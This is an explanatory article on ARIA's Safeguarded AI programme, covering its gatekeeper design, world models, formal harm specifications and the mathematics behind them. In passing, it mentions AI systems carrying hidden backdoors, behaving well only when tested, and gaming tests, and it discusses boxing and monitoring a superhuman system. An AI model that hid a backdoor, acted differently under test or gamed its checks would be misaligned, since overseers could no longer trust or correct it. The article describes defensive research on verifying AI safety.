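# How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme plans to write and check safety specifications

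## What the programme set out to build

Safeguarded AI is a £59m British research programme on mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds and runs it. In a 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA describes itself as a funder of research that Parliament set up by statute, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its sponsor. Work began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027, according to the second version of the programme's founding document or "thesis" (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026).

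David Dalrymple, a software engineer generally known as davidad who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed the programme and led its first phase. Nora Ammann, who had worked on it as technical specialist since before the launch, then took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or device has a stated property. Engineers have long used it on aircraft controllers and some security software, and Dalrymple wanted to extend it to AI systems that run physical operations. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the thesis, set the goal of demonstrating, in at least one narrow field, an AI system that has a proven safety bound and outperforms existing operations. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds, and the candidates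 included balancing an electricity grid and managing supply chains. Dalrymple's larger hope was that governments and companies would come to agree to use very powerful AI only inside arrangements of this kind.

### The gatekeeper design

Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper", a word he used both for an AI system that monitors another and for the whole procedure by which an AI agent gets permission to act. The relevant sense here is the procedure, which allows an agent to act only if somebody has shown that the agent meets a safety specification relative to a world model.

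Both terms come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a framework with three components. The world model describes mathematically which states a system and its surroundings can be in, and how those states change. The safety specification formally states which behaviours are acceptable. The verifier establishes, with a proof or at least a numerical bound, that the AI system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

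A hypothetical AI system dispatches power on a grid by deciding every five minutes how much each power station and battery should deliver, so that supply matches demand.

Grid engineers, with AI assistants, first write the world model, which describes the output of each station, the charge in each battery, the flow on each line, the demand in each district, and the rules by which all of these change. A trajectory is one possible course of these states over time. The assistants can draft pieces of the model from spreadsheets, engineering drawings or scientific papers, but humans review each change in a version control system like those programmers use for code. Nobody can give a sound probability for some quantities, such as, perhaps, how households will respond to an entirely new tariff. The model can then hold a set of possible responses without ranking them, and any later proof has to work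 for every member of the set. Uncertainty of this kind, which a single probability can't express, is called Knightian uncertainty.

The engineers also write the specification. For the grid, it might require that the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours stay below one in ten thousand, with "blackout" defined in terms of the model's variables. Dalrymple did not want engineers to choose that number alone, so his plan included deliberation by the people the risk affects.

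Developers next train a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, to dispatch power. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for good results over many simulated runs. In Dalrymple's variant, training must produce a network that both performs well and is easy to verify, and developers may have to prune the network or distil it into a smaller one to make verification easier. If the verifier finds a situation in which the dispatcher would break the specification, developers use that situation for further training.

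Another AI system then searches for a proof that the trained dispatcher meets the specification and produces a certificate, which is data that accompanies a claim and lets a simple program check that the claim is true. For example, the factors of a large number can be very hard to find, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

The simple program is the proof checker, which accepts or rejects the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, so people need to understand only the checker, not the AI system or the proof. Much of the design follows from this. In the first thesis, the AI assistants that help to write models and specifications stay at roughly human level, because humans have to judge their suggestions. The AI system behind the training and the proof search may be far beyond human level, because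 the checker judges the certificate and rejects a false proof however clever it is. In 2025, ARIA described this stronger system as unsafe to deploy directly, but usable if securely boxed.

If the checker accepts the proof, the operators put the dispatcher to work. A monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model and raises an alarm if the real grid departs from what the proof assumed. There is also a backup controller, designed only to bring the grid to a safe state, not to run it cheaply. In one scheme that Dalrymple cites, the verifier checks before every action that the backup could very probably still rescue the grid afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once. The argument for safety is therefore an induction, since each successful check establishes that the backup can cope if the next check fails or times out. Simply switching the dispatcher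 off would not be safe, because consumers would go on drawing power. Dalrymple and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely disable while the car is moving.

The first thesis presented the backup controller as one technique among several. A later revision of *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) made it a stated aim of the training work. The backup would have stronger guarantees than the main controller in a wider range of situations, but it would perform less well.

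### Why tests fall short

Developers of frontier models rely largely on two kinds of test, and Dalrymple considered neither sufficient. In an evaluation, the tester puts a finite set of questions to the model, samples its answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. The developer releases the model if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer releases the model if they fail. Either test can show that a problem exists, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because users will phrase things in ways nobody tried and build the model into larger programs nobody tested.

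Dalrymple and colleagues support the point with the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers also describe two harder cases: someone may have planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger, or the system may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

Even honest and extensive testing supports only modest reliability figures. The same paper describes an imagined autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is somewhat generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The paper adds that the inference holds only while conditions stay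 the same, and that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

A proof has a different logical form. An eval gives an average over a finite sample. What Dalrymple wanted was a statement of the form

for every C in I: P(the trajectory is unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p

where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions and p is the agreed limit. Testers might run the dispatcher through ten thousand simulated winter days and never meet the one combination of a failed line, still air and empty batteries that brings the grid down. If the model allows that combination, the proof has to deal with it, whether or not anybody thought of it. Dalrymple made the same point in an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), where he added that a proof checker is much harder than a set of tests for an AI system to game.

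The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, however. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how model error weakens it. If a controller provably meets its specification in the model over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the controller meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a dispatcher that acts every five minutes, n is 105,120 in a year. Even with ε at one in a million, the guarantee for the year is only about 90%, which no grid operator would accept as protection against blackouts. The guarantee is stronger over shorter periods, and they suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

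The paper's general reply to doubts about world models is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, but tests are still useful because a test on the real grid can expose an error that the model and the proof share. The paper itself recommends a portfolio of methods, ranging from tests that need few resources to proofs.

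It also grades verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for humans to read), and places the threshold for strong guarantees at level 8, where a finite run yields a known bound on what remains unchecked. The later revision of the thesis set the programme's range at levels 7 to 9. Level 7 is below that threshold and gives full coverage only in the limit of unlimited computing time. So before most of the teams had started, the programme had allowed for something weaker than proof, in case proof turned out to be too hard.

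### Why physical harm needs a world model

Researchers can prove some properties of an AI system without describing its surroundings. Robustness to altered inputs is the standard example. Suppose a network f classifies a power line as damaged or undamaged from an image x taken by a camera on the line. Robustness at x means that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by less than some small amount. This condition involves only the network, its inputs and its outputs, so a verifier needs no information about power lines.

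"The dispatcher will not cause a blackout" is a different kind of claim. The dispatcher's output is a list of numbers, such as 400 megawatts from one station and 150 from another. Whether that output causes a blackout depends on the capacity of the lines, the demand that evening and the wind, and a verifier can reason about those conditions only if somebody has described them. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish robustness, which relates inputs to outputs, from physical safety, which relates inputs to outcomes.

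A model of the grid can leave out most of the world, but it must include every path by which the dispatcher could cause the harm in the specification. Exact physics alone would not provide all of those paths. In the paper's example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics, so those facts have to come from measurement and expert knowledge. Because the proof assumes the model is true, Dalrymple required teams of humans to audit it. He therefore also required a modelling language that people can read and a proof checker can process.

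### The objection and the toolkit

Many people doubted that any of this could start. Dalrymple divided their doubts into three claims and assigned one to each area of the programme. The Machine Learning area was to refute the claim that AI systems with proven safety could never compete economically, and the Applications area the claim that nobody would adopt them. The toolkit work was to refute the most basic claim, that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.

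The objection is strong. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would take a very detailed world model and a definition of harm that settles disputed cases. Easier substitutes for "harm" tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them.

Dalrymple planned to answer the objection by demonstration. He wanted a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems and connect them with other people's. A lockdown in a model of an epidemic, for instance, would change the demand in a model of the grid. But his criteria for a first application limit what success could prove. He asked for fields that scientists already understand in principle, where measurements are available and small disturbances do not make prediction unreliable. A power grid meets these criteria, but the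 objection is weakest in such fields, and a good specification for a grid would not show that one could be written for a chatbot.

The toolkit handles world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA divides the work into four parts, numbered TA1.1 to TA1.4 ("TA" for technical area), and calls the teams it funds Creators. Theory develops the mathematical language for expressing all three kinds of artefact. Backend is the software that stores them, tracks their versions and checks proofs. It should also return a counterexample or a useful error message when a proof fails. Interfaces covers the tools that experts and AI assistants use to write and review the artefacts. Sociotechnical covers how the people affected decide which risks are acceptable. Dalrymple moved it from the Machine Learning area in the later revision, arguing that successful applications would depend on it as much as on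 the software.

In 2024, TA1 covered the whole toolkit, TA2 was Machine Learning and TA3 was Applications. ARIA has since cancelled Machine Learning and renumbered Applications as TA2, so "TA2" in Ammann's thesis refers to the same area as "TA3" in Dalrymple's.

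## What the programme means by a safety specification

In the grid example, the engineers set a ceiling on the probability of a blackout. Dalrymple's definition of a specification covers such ceilings and more complicated statements. In the first thesis, he defined a formal specification as a predicate about "counterfactual probabilities about the distribution of trajectories" through a system's possible states.

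A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a given thing. "The lights go out at some point" is a predicate of a single trajectory. A probabilistic model allows many trajectories, some more likely than others, and "the probability of a blackout is below one in ten thousand" is a predicate of the whole distribution over trajectories. A counterfactual predicate compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, so it applies to pairs of trajectories, one in which the AI system acts and one in which it doesn't.

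### The harm formula

Dalrymple's example is a limit on the chance that an AI controller harms somebody:

E over ω∼Ω of ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

It is easiest to read from the inside out. ω is one complete set of values for the unknowns, such as tonight's wind, each household's demand and the minute at which a transformer fails. Ω is the space from which ω is randomly drawn. A footnote elsewhere in the thesis describes it as the space of exogenous conditions, those that arise outside the system under study. The world model has an empty slot, S, for a controller. For a fixed ω, the model returns a single trajectory with the AI controller in the slot and another with DoNothing. Programmers do something similar when they run a simulation twice with the same random seed and change one setting, so any difference in the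 result must come from that setting.

V is the set of people whom the specification protects, and v is one of them. Harmed(v) is true of a trajectory in which v comes to harm. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". For a given ω, the statement in the outer brackets is true if at least one person comes to harm under the AI controller but would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. E is the average over all ω, weighted by their probability. The statement counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, so its average is the probability that it is true. The formula requires that probability to be below one in ten thousand.

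Because the same v appears on both sides of the "and", rescuing one person does not offset harming another. The formula also treats one victim the same as a million, since ∃ requires only one. It doesn't specify a time period, so the engineers have to decide how long a trajectory lasts. The length matters because a risk of one in ten thousand per day adds up to about 3.6% over a year. In the later revision, Dalrymple asked for domain-specific guarantees that cover a finite horizon.

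Somebody also has to define "Harmed" in terms of the model's variables. Dalrymple expected the world model's language to be enough for this, though he thought it would need extending to express counterfactual comparisons and probability limits. The revision replaces the sample predicate "Harmed" with "Injured", which is narrower and easier to define but leaves out the shopkeeper who loses a freezer full of stock.

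### Two blackout rates and a missing number

If a blackout affects everyone on the grid alike, the formula reduces to the chance that a day has a blackout when the AI acts but would have had none if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the daily risk of a blackout is 0.5% if the AI does nothing and 0.7% if it acts, and the specification allows a 0.3% chance that the AI causes a blackout. The difference between the two risks is 0.2%, but this doesn't show that the dispatcher meets the limit, because the AI may prevent some blackouts and cause others.

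Imagine 1,000 equally likely days, each with its own weather, demand and equipment failures. Five of them have a blackout if the AI does nothing, and seven if it acts. If the five are all among the seven, the AI causes two blackouts, or 0.2%. If no day belongs to both groups, the AI causes all seven and prevents five others, and the figure is 0.7%. In general,

P(the AI causes a blackout) = P(blackout under the AI) − P(blackout in both cases)

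where the last term can be anything from 0 to 0.5%. To stay within 0.3%, at least four of the five do-nothing blackouts must also happen under the AI. If the two cases were statistically independent, the answer would be almost 0.7%.

At one extreme, storms might cause all five of the do-nothing blackouts, with the dispatcher unable to prevent any of them and causing two more by overloading a line on two other days. At the other, sudden peaks in evening demand might cause the five, and the dispatcher might prevent them all but cause seven morning blackouts by emptying the batteries overnight. The blackout rates are the same in both cases, but only the first dispatcher would meet the limit.

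More testing can't show which story is true, because nobody can run the same day twice. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes the general point that the quantity depends on the outcomes of two incompatible actions, and no data set contains both. The paper's remedy is a structural causal model, in which a deterministic function computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, so all the randomness is in the noise. To find out what would have happened under a different action, one keeps the noise the same, changes the action and recomputes everything that follows from it. Dalrymple's formula works in the same way, with ω as the noise. The engineers must therefore know something about mechanisms, such as the load at which a line trips, and two models can give the same pair of blackout rates but different overlaps.

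Without a causal model, a careful verifier would have to assume the worst case. Richens and colleagues note that one can still calculate tight upper bounds on harm. For the dispatcher, the upper bound is 0.7%, the same as its blackout rate, so the comparison with doing nothing would not have helped the engineers.

A medical example in the same paper shows why the comparison is useful. Half of the people with a certain disease die if they go untreated. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate. The mild treatment kills nobody, but half of those killed by the drastic one, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the mild treatment, and survival rates alone can't explain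 why.

They also prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. The dispatcher's two blackout rates therefore show only that harm exceeds benefit by 0.2 percentage points. The harm could be 0.2% with no benefit, or 0.7% with a 0.5% benefit.

Such calculations are feasible in at least some real cases. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a dose-response model they had fitted to data from a randomised trial, and found doses that were significantly less harmful than the standard method's choices and no less effective. But a dose-response model is much simpler than a model of a national grid, and their main results assume that the causal model is known.

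### Harm and regret in the work of Halpern

The later revision refers readers to two works by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, one on measuring harm and the other on decisions under uncertainty. Halpern also co-authored the framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, compare what happened to a person with what each alternative action would have brought. For each alternative they compute

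max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and the largest result is the harm. Here u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, or how good it is for the person, and u(o′) is the utility of the outcome under the alternative. The default utility, d, is a reference level below which an outcome can count as harm. An alternative enters the calculation only if choosing the actual action instead of it caused the difference in outcome.

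Suppose utility is hours of electricity per day, and the default is the 22 hours that is normal in the district. The dispatcher's plan gives a household 20 hours. Doing nothing would have given it 12, and another available plan would have given it 24. The dispatcher's plan does no harm compared with doing nothing, because min(22, 12) − 20 is negative. Compared with the other plan, the harm is min(22, 24) − 20, or 2 hours, so the household has suffered a harm of 2. Without the default, it would be 4. Dalrymple's formula gives a different answer. If Harmed means "gets less than 22 hours", the household is harmed both under the dispatcher's plan and if the dispatcher does nothing, so the formula counts no harm against the dispatcher.

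The two approaches also differ on causation. Dalrymple's formula is a "but-for" test, in which the AI causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the dispatcher overloads a line at six o'clock and brings down the grid, and a storm would have brought it down at five past six. The same people lose power either way, so the AI scores zero. Beckers and colleagues use a definition that lets one hold some of the actual facts fixed while imagining the alternative. In this case, one can hold fixed that the storm did not bring down the grid, because the grid had already failed. Without the overload, the grid would then have stayed up, so the overload is a cause of the blackout.

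Because of these differences, Beckers and colleagues put the harm at 16% of patients for the mild treatment and 20% for the drastic one, whereas Richens and colleagues put it at 0% and 10%. The 20% apparently includes everyone the drastic treatment kills, even those the disease would have killed anyway. The 16% counts the patients who die under the mild treatment but would have been cured by the drastic one, which is four fifths of the 20% who die under the mild treatment.

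Beckers and colleagues object that the account of harm by Richens and colleagues relies on but-for causation, compares each treatment only with no treatment, and takes the result of no treatment as the default. The formula in the first thesis has all three features, so Dalrymple was recommending a theory that conflicts with his original example. He may have wanted only to show that a choice existed. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of harm either. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) distinguishes causal accounts from counterfactual comparative ones, with many variants of each. Beckers and colleagues also quote the philosopher Bradley, who calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks better-behaved notions should replace it.

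The other reference is to minimax weighted expected regret, a decision rule that Halpern and Samantha Leung proposed in 2012 for situations where several probability distributions are possible. Each distribution gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how credible it is. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result any available choice would have given in the same circumstances. To apply the rule, one multiplies each choice's expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, then takes the choice whose largest product is smallest.

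Suppose the operators must decide whether to keep a reserve station running when a new tariff starts. If households hardly react (weight 1), keeping it running is wasteful and has an expected regret of 4. If households all move their demand to the same hour (weight 0.5), closing it has an expected regret of 10. The largest weighted regret is 4 for running the station and 5 for closing it, so the operators keep it running. If new measurements later reduce the weight on households all moving their demand to 0.3, the largest weighted regret for closing falls to 3, and the operators close the station.

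In the April 2024 call for proposals on Theory, Dalrymple kept the requirement that a proof work for every model in the set. Under that requirement, one far-fetched model could make the limit on harm impossible to meet. Weights would soften the requirement, but Dalrymple did not explain how a specification would use them, and the revision only lists regret calculations among the operations that a specification language would need. Like the measure of harm in Beckers and colleagues, regret compares the AI's choice with the best alternative, which is often a harder standard than doing nothing.

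### Doing nothing as the baseline

A dispatcher that never acts satisfies the harm formula at any limit, because its trajectory is identical to the do-nothing one. The formula therefore can't count an omission as harm. If the dispatcher detects that a line is about to fail and could prevent a blackout but does not, the people who lose power would also have lost it in the do-nothing case. Dalrymple planned for specifications of task success alongside those of safety, which could exclude an idle dispatcher, but leaving people without heating in January would then count as poor performance rather than harm.

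Power grids pose a worse problem, because doing nothing is itself dangerous. Suppose the grid fails on 99.995% of days if nobody dispatches power. The AI can cause a blackout only on a day that would otherwise not have had one, so the probability in the formula is at most 0.005%, below Dalrymple's limit of 0.01%. Every possible controller passes, including one designed to black out the country.

Dalrymple left "DoNothing" undefined, and its definition affects what counts as harm. It could mean sending no instructions, repeating the last ones or leaving the job to the people who do it now. Richens and colleagues recommend choosing a default that suits the case, such as a placebo when judging a medicine, or standard clinical practice when judging whether a doctor was negligent. The natural default for the dispatcher is the present control room. An idle dispatcher would then count as causing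 harm whenever the human operators would have prevented a blackout, and the saboteur would fail at once. But the engineers would have to model the human operators, which is harder than modelling inactivity, and the AI would also be allowed to cause any blackout that the operators would have caused themselves. Another possible default is the backup controller, which should be easier to model than the human operators but would set a low standard if it performs poorly.

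The engineers also have to decide when the do-nothing trajectory begins. If they verify the dispatcher again every month, each new comparison starts from a grid that the dispatcher has already shaped. After some years the control room may have lost most of its experienced staff, which would make doing nothing far more dangerous than it was at the start. The dispatcher would look safer by comparison as the grid came to depend on it more. Starting every comparison from the day of installation would avoid this, but each year it becomes harder to say what the grid would have been like without the AI.

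A plain limit on the probability of a blackout needs no baseline, but it can be impossible to meet where blackouts are already common. If storms cause blackouts on an old grid on 0.5% of days whatever anyone does, no dispatcher can meet a limit of 0.3%, even if it causes no blackouts itself. It would probably be best to set both a fairly loose limit on all blackouts and a strict limit on those the AI causes.

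### Small risks and many people

The statement in the formula is true if even one person is harmed, so the limit applies to the probability of any harm, however many people are harmed. A dispatcher with a 0.009% chance of harming a million people at once therefore passes, although the expected number of victims is 90. Another dispatcher gives each of a million people an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being harmed. It fails because the probability that it harms at least one of them is about 0.1%, ten times the limit, even though the expected number of victims is 0.001. To meet the limit when a million people face equal and independent risks, each person's risk can be at most about one in ten billion.

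A limit on the expected number of victims would rank these two dispatchers correctly, but Beckers and colleagues show that adding up expected harm has problems too. A policy that does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems much worse if all 1,000 belong to one poor minority than if they are selected at random. People also object more to a policy certain to harm one particular person than to one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, although the expected harm is equal.

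One proposal applies a weighting function w to each person's probability of harm and adds the results, giving w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ). Beckers and colleagues found this insufficient because some judgements make sense only if people treat tiny probabilities as zero, and others only if people exaggerate them. A safety limit of one in ten thousand lies in the range where such judgements are unreliable, which makes it harder to decide what the limit should be.

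The formula can also reject a system that makes people much safer overall. Suppose a dispatcher reduces the daily blackout risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, but its blackouts fall on days that would otherwise have had none. It has a 0.1% chance of causing a blackout each day, again ten times the limit, and the formula doesn't count the 0.5% risk that it removes. Vaccines raise the same issue, since a few people may react badly to a vaccine that protects many more.

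Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility instead of setting a fixed limit. λ measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm, and a unit of harm counts 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit. The safer dispatcher, with a benefit of 0.5% and a harm of 0.1%, would be acceptable for any λ below 4. A fixed limit is stricter and easier to check, but the public might reasonably prefer the safer dispatcher.

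### Harms that nobody defined

Suppose the cheapest way to meet the evening peak is to run an old diesel station next to a school, and the engineers defined harm as loss of supply. The dispatcher runs the station every evening and the children at the after-school club breathe the exhaust, but the probability in the formula is zero. The mistake may be in the predicate, if the model includes emissions but the definition of Harmed does not. It may be in the model, if the engineers left out air quality. V may also be too small, for instance if it covers only the company's customers and the school has another supplier.

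The objection is that any list of forbidden outcomes will have gaps of this kind. People can't write down in advance everything they care about, and they notice much of it only when it is violated. A proof does not close the gaps, because it shows only that the dispatcher avoids the harms on the list. Optimisation makes the gaps more dangerous. A human operator might stumble on the diesel station, whereas training searches for anything that improves performance within the limits, and options that cause damage nobody has forbidden are often cheap. If the engineers add exhaust to the list, the dispatcher may move on to the next cheapest option that causes an unlisted harm, and a more capable system will find more of these options.

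The usual reply is that limits on a bounded task need not state everything that people value. A bridge's weight limit, for example, keeps people safe without defining human welfare. The plan partly supports this reply, because Dalrymple asked in the revision for specifications that concentrate on harm arising within the system itself. The dispatcher can affect people only through the power stations and batteries that take its instructions, so the engineers can examine these one at a time.

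They can also set limits without knowing which harms the limits prevent. A rule that no station may run for longer than it did in any of the last ten years would have protected the children even if nobody had thought about their lungs. Such a rule reduces performance, because it also excludes harmless new ways of running the grid.

Dalrymple expected people to correct specifications as they went along. His call for proposals on Theory describes updates that let the people affected respond to unforeseen complexities, and his plan for Interfaces included red-teaming and writing new specifications when the old ones fell short. Ammann wants auditing tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions before anyone relies on a proof. Correcting a specification after the event is good enough when people notice the harm quickly, as with diesel exhaust they can smell within days, but not when the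 harm takes decades to appear or cannot be undone.

The reply is therefore convincing for systems that have few ways of affecting people, such as the dispatcher, but not for a chatbot. Dalrymple's largest ambition, in the same call, is a difficult case. He imagined a combined model of all the processes critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe, and this model would define safety for a worldwide network of safeguarding AI systems. The list of forbidden outcomes could be fairly short, since few events are catastrophes. But no narrow task would limit the ways they could happen, and a specification can't prevent a catastrophe that happens in a way the model leaves out.

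### From two moments to temporal logic

The first thesis contains a second form of specification, for claims about one part of a system between two moments:

for every θ in Θ: P( B(x(t₁(θ)), θ) | A(x(t₀(θ)), θ) ) lies between l(θ) and u(θ)

x(t) is the state of the part at time t. The precondition A holds at t₀, and the formula limits the probability that the postcondition B holds at t₁. θ stands for the details that vary from case to case, and the limits l and u may depend on it. For a battery, A could be "the charge at 17:00 is θ megawatt-hours" and B "the battery is empty at 18:00", with an upper limit that falls as θ rises. The lower limit is useful for things that ought to happen. For example, it could be set at 99% for the probability that the backup controller restores normal operation within five minutes.

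Claims of this kind can be combined to cover longer periods. A day contains 288 steps of five minutes. If the chance of leaving the safe states in one step is at most about 3.5 in ten million, the chance of leaving them at any point in the day is at most one in ten thousand. The one-step claim must hold for every θ, because a step may begin in any safe state that the previous step produced.

This form describes only one trajectory, so it contains no counterfactual. Engineers could still express the harm formula in it by combining two copies of the grid, one with the AI and one without, in a single larger model and giving both the same ω. B would then be "somebody has come to harm in one copy and is unharmed in the other".

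It is less convenient for events that come and go. If B is "the grid is down at 18:00", a blackout from 17:20 to 17:40 escapes it, unless the engineers add a variable that records whether there has been a blackout. In the Theory call, Dalrymple asked for a language that could combine many inequalities between probabilities at different times, such as "a blackout at 18:00 is at most half as likely as a line failure at 17:00". He added that the language "may" also support a richer probabilistic temporal logic. A temporal logic has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a probabilistic one also has limits on probability. One could then write

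P ≥ 0.999 ( always: if a line overloads, then within ten minutes the overload ends )

which covers the whole course of events and how quickly the dispatcher must respond.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann made this option central, describing specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries. The change suits the programme's new emphasis on software security, where many requirements concern the order of events, such as a program never releasing data before it has checked a password. She kept the comparison with doing nothing only as an example, expressed in words. She dropped the formula, the limit of one in ten thousand and the references to Halpern's work on harm and regret.

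The verbal version is less exact than the formula it replaces. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This could mean the probability that the AI harms somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed, as in Dalrymple's formula, or it could mean the increase in the probability of harm when the AI acts, which is the difference between two rates. If the risk of a blackout rises from 0.5% to 0.7% when the dispatcher acts, and the limit is 0.3%, the dispatcher meets the limit under the second reading, but nobody can tell whether it does under the first without a causal model.

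## The mathematical theory of world models

Proving that the dispatcher is safe requires a single mathematical description of the whole grid, but the engineers currently describe its parts in different mathematical languages. A differential equation describes how fast a quantity changes, which suits the charge in a battery. A Markov process moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, which suits a generator that may fail. A Petri net describes events that take up and release resources, such as a transformer repair that uses one spare part and occupies one crew until the work is done.

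Whether the battery runs out before a crew can repair a failed generator depends on all three. Engineers can already simulate the mixture, but each run gives only one trajectory. A proof about all trajectories requires an exact definition of the mixture.

In his April 2024 call, Dalrymple asked the Theory teams for a framework that would supply such definitions. It would have a syntax, which determines what counts as a well-formed model and how a computer stores it, and a formal semantics, which gives every well-formed model a mathematical meaning. He listed more than twenty kinds of model it might cover, from ordinary differential equations to games with many players. The list included large language models, treated as programs that make random choices.

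He also wanted engineers to be able to join different kinds of models in three ways. A system can switch between modes, as when a power line trips and part of the grid keeps running on its own, described by different equations. Two systems can run side by side and share a boundary, as when models of two regions must use the same value for the power flowing between them. The output of one model can also set a parameter of another, as when a weather model determines how much power a wind farm produces.

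The framework would also describe how two models of the same thing relate. A simple model may behave exactly like a detailed one, allow everything the detailed one allows and more, or differ from it by at most a known amount.

### A framework instead of a list

An ontology here is a list of the kinds of things in the world and the relations they can have. For an electricity grid, it might contain power stations, lines, batteries and households. Dalrymple did not want the programme to write such a list. He cited *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that the outside world is endlessly complex and that researchers should build in only general methods for capturing that complexity.

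A fixed list becomes a problem when the grid changes. An electric car draws power like a household, can feed power back like a battery, and may be parked in a different district each evening. If the language has only consumers and batteries with fixed locations, the engineers have to change the language itself and the tools and proofs that rely on it.

A meta-ontology is a framework in which people can define their own ontologies. One of Dalrymple's examples is the theory of ordinary differential equations, which includes no concept of a battery or a car but can be used to model either. It is poorly suited to modelling a generator that fails at random, so the programme needs something more general. Ammann likewise explains that the programme isn't adopting any one existing language because each would limit the possible applications in advance.

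A framework that admits every conceivable model supports few theorems, because little is true of all models. Ammann therefore asks for a framework expressive enough to cover the systems relevant to the programme, but structured enough that people and AI agents can reason about them efficiently.

Dalrymple required only that a model's state space be σ-compact, which means that it is a union of countably many compact pieces. He did not want to limit models to finitely many states, or to states that finitely many numbers can describe. On a line or in ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges, like the set of all charges from 0 to 100 megawatt-hours. The entire number line is not compact, but it is σ-compact, because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on together cover it.

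Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann explains the choice, but compact sets are convenient for proofs because they resemble finite ones. If open regions cover a compact set, finitely many of them are enough to cover it. So if a verifier can show that each state in a compact set has a safe open region around it, finitely many of those regions will cover the whole set.

Some infinite-dimensional spaces are also σ-compact. For example, a state might give the temperature at every point along a cable. For each n, the temperature profiles that stay between −n and n degrees and change by at most n degrees per metre form a compact set. The space of all profiles with some limit on their steepness is the union of these sets, so it is σ-compact. The space of all continuous profiles is not σ-compact, at least when the distance between two profiles is their largest difference in temperature.

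### The bet on diagrams

Ammann describes the choice of mathematics as a bet on categorical and diagrammatic foundations. Category theory studies how things compose. A category has objects, arrows between them, and a rule for following one arrow with another. An arrow can stand for a function, a process or a machine with inputs and outputs, so a theorem about arrows in general applies to all of these. Engineers already draw circuits and Petri nets, and compilers turn programs into trees. Ammann argues that these diagrams and trees are all collections of objects related under specific rules, so one framework can represent them all.

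In a string diagram, boxes stand for systems and wires for whatever passes between them. The drawing is the syntax. To give it a meaning, one assigns a mathematical system to each box and an operation to each way of wiring boxes together, so that

meaning(A wired to B) = meaning(A) combined with meaning(B)

In the same drawing of a generator and a battery, the boxes can then represent either differential equations or Markov processes. The equation also lets a team replace its battery model without rewriting the rest of the grid model.

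Dalrymple wanted to compare models as well as wire them together. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, handle both with double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. One kind connects systems to each other, and the other maps one system to another, for example a detailed model to a coarse one. A theory of systems, in their sense, has to explain how the two kinds interact. For example, if a coarse battery correctly summarises a detailed one, and a coarse generator does the same for a detailed generator, the theory has to show whether the coarse pair, wired together, correctly summarises the detailed pair. David Jaz Myers leads one of the Theory teams, at Topos Research UK, whose project is to develop this approach for the programme.

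### Proving the whole from its parts

A system of ten components, each with a thousand states, has 10³⁰ joint states, far too many to check one by one. In an appendix to his thesis, Dalrymple asked whether one could build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs for its components. Capucci and Myers (2026) give a partial answer in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. ARIA funded both authors, and Matteo Capucci leads a Theory project on specification languages.

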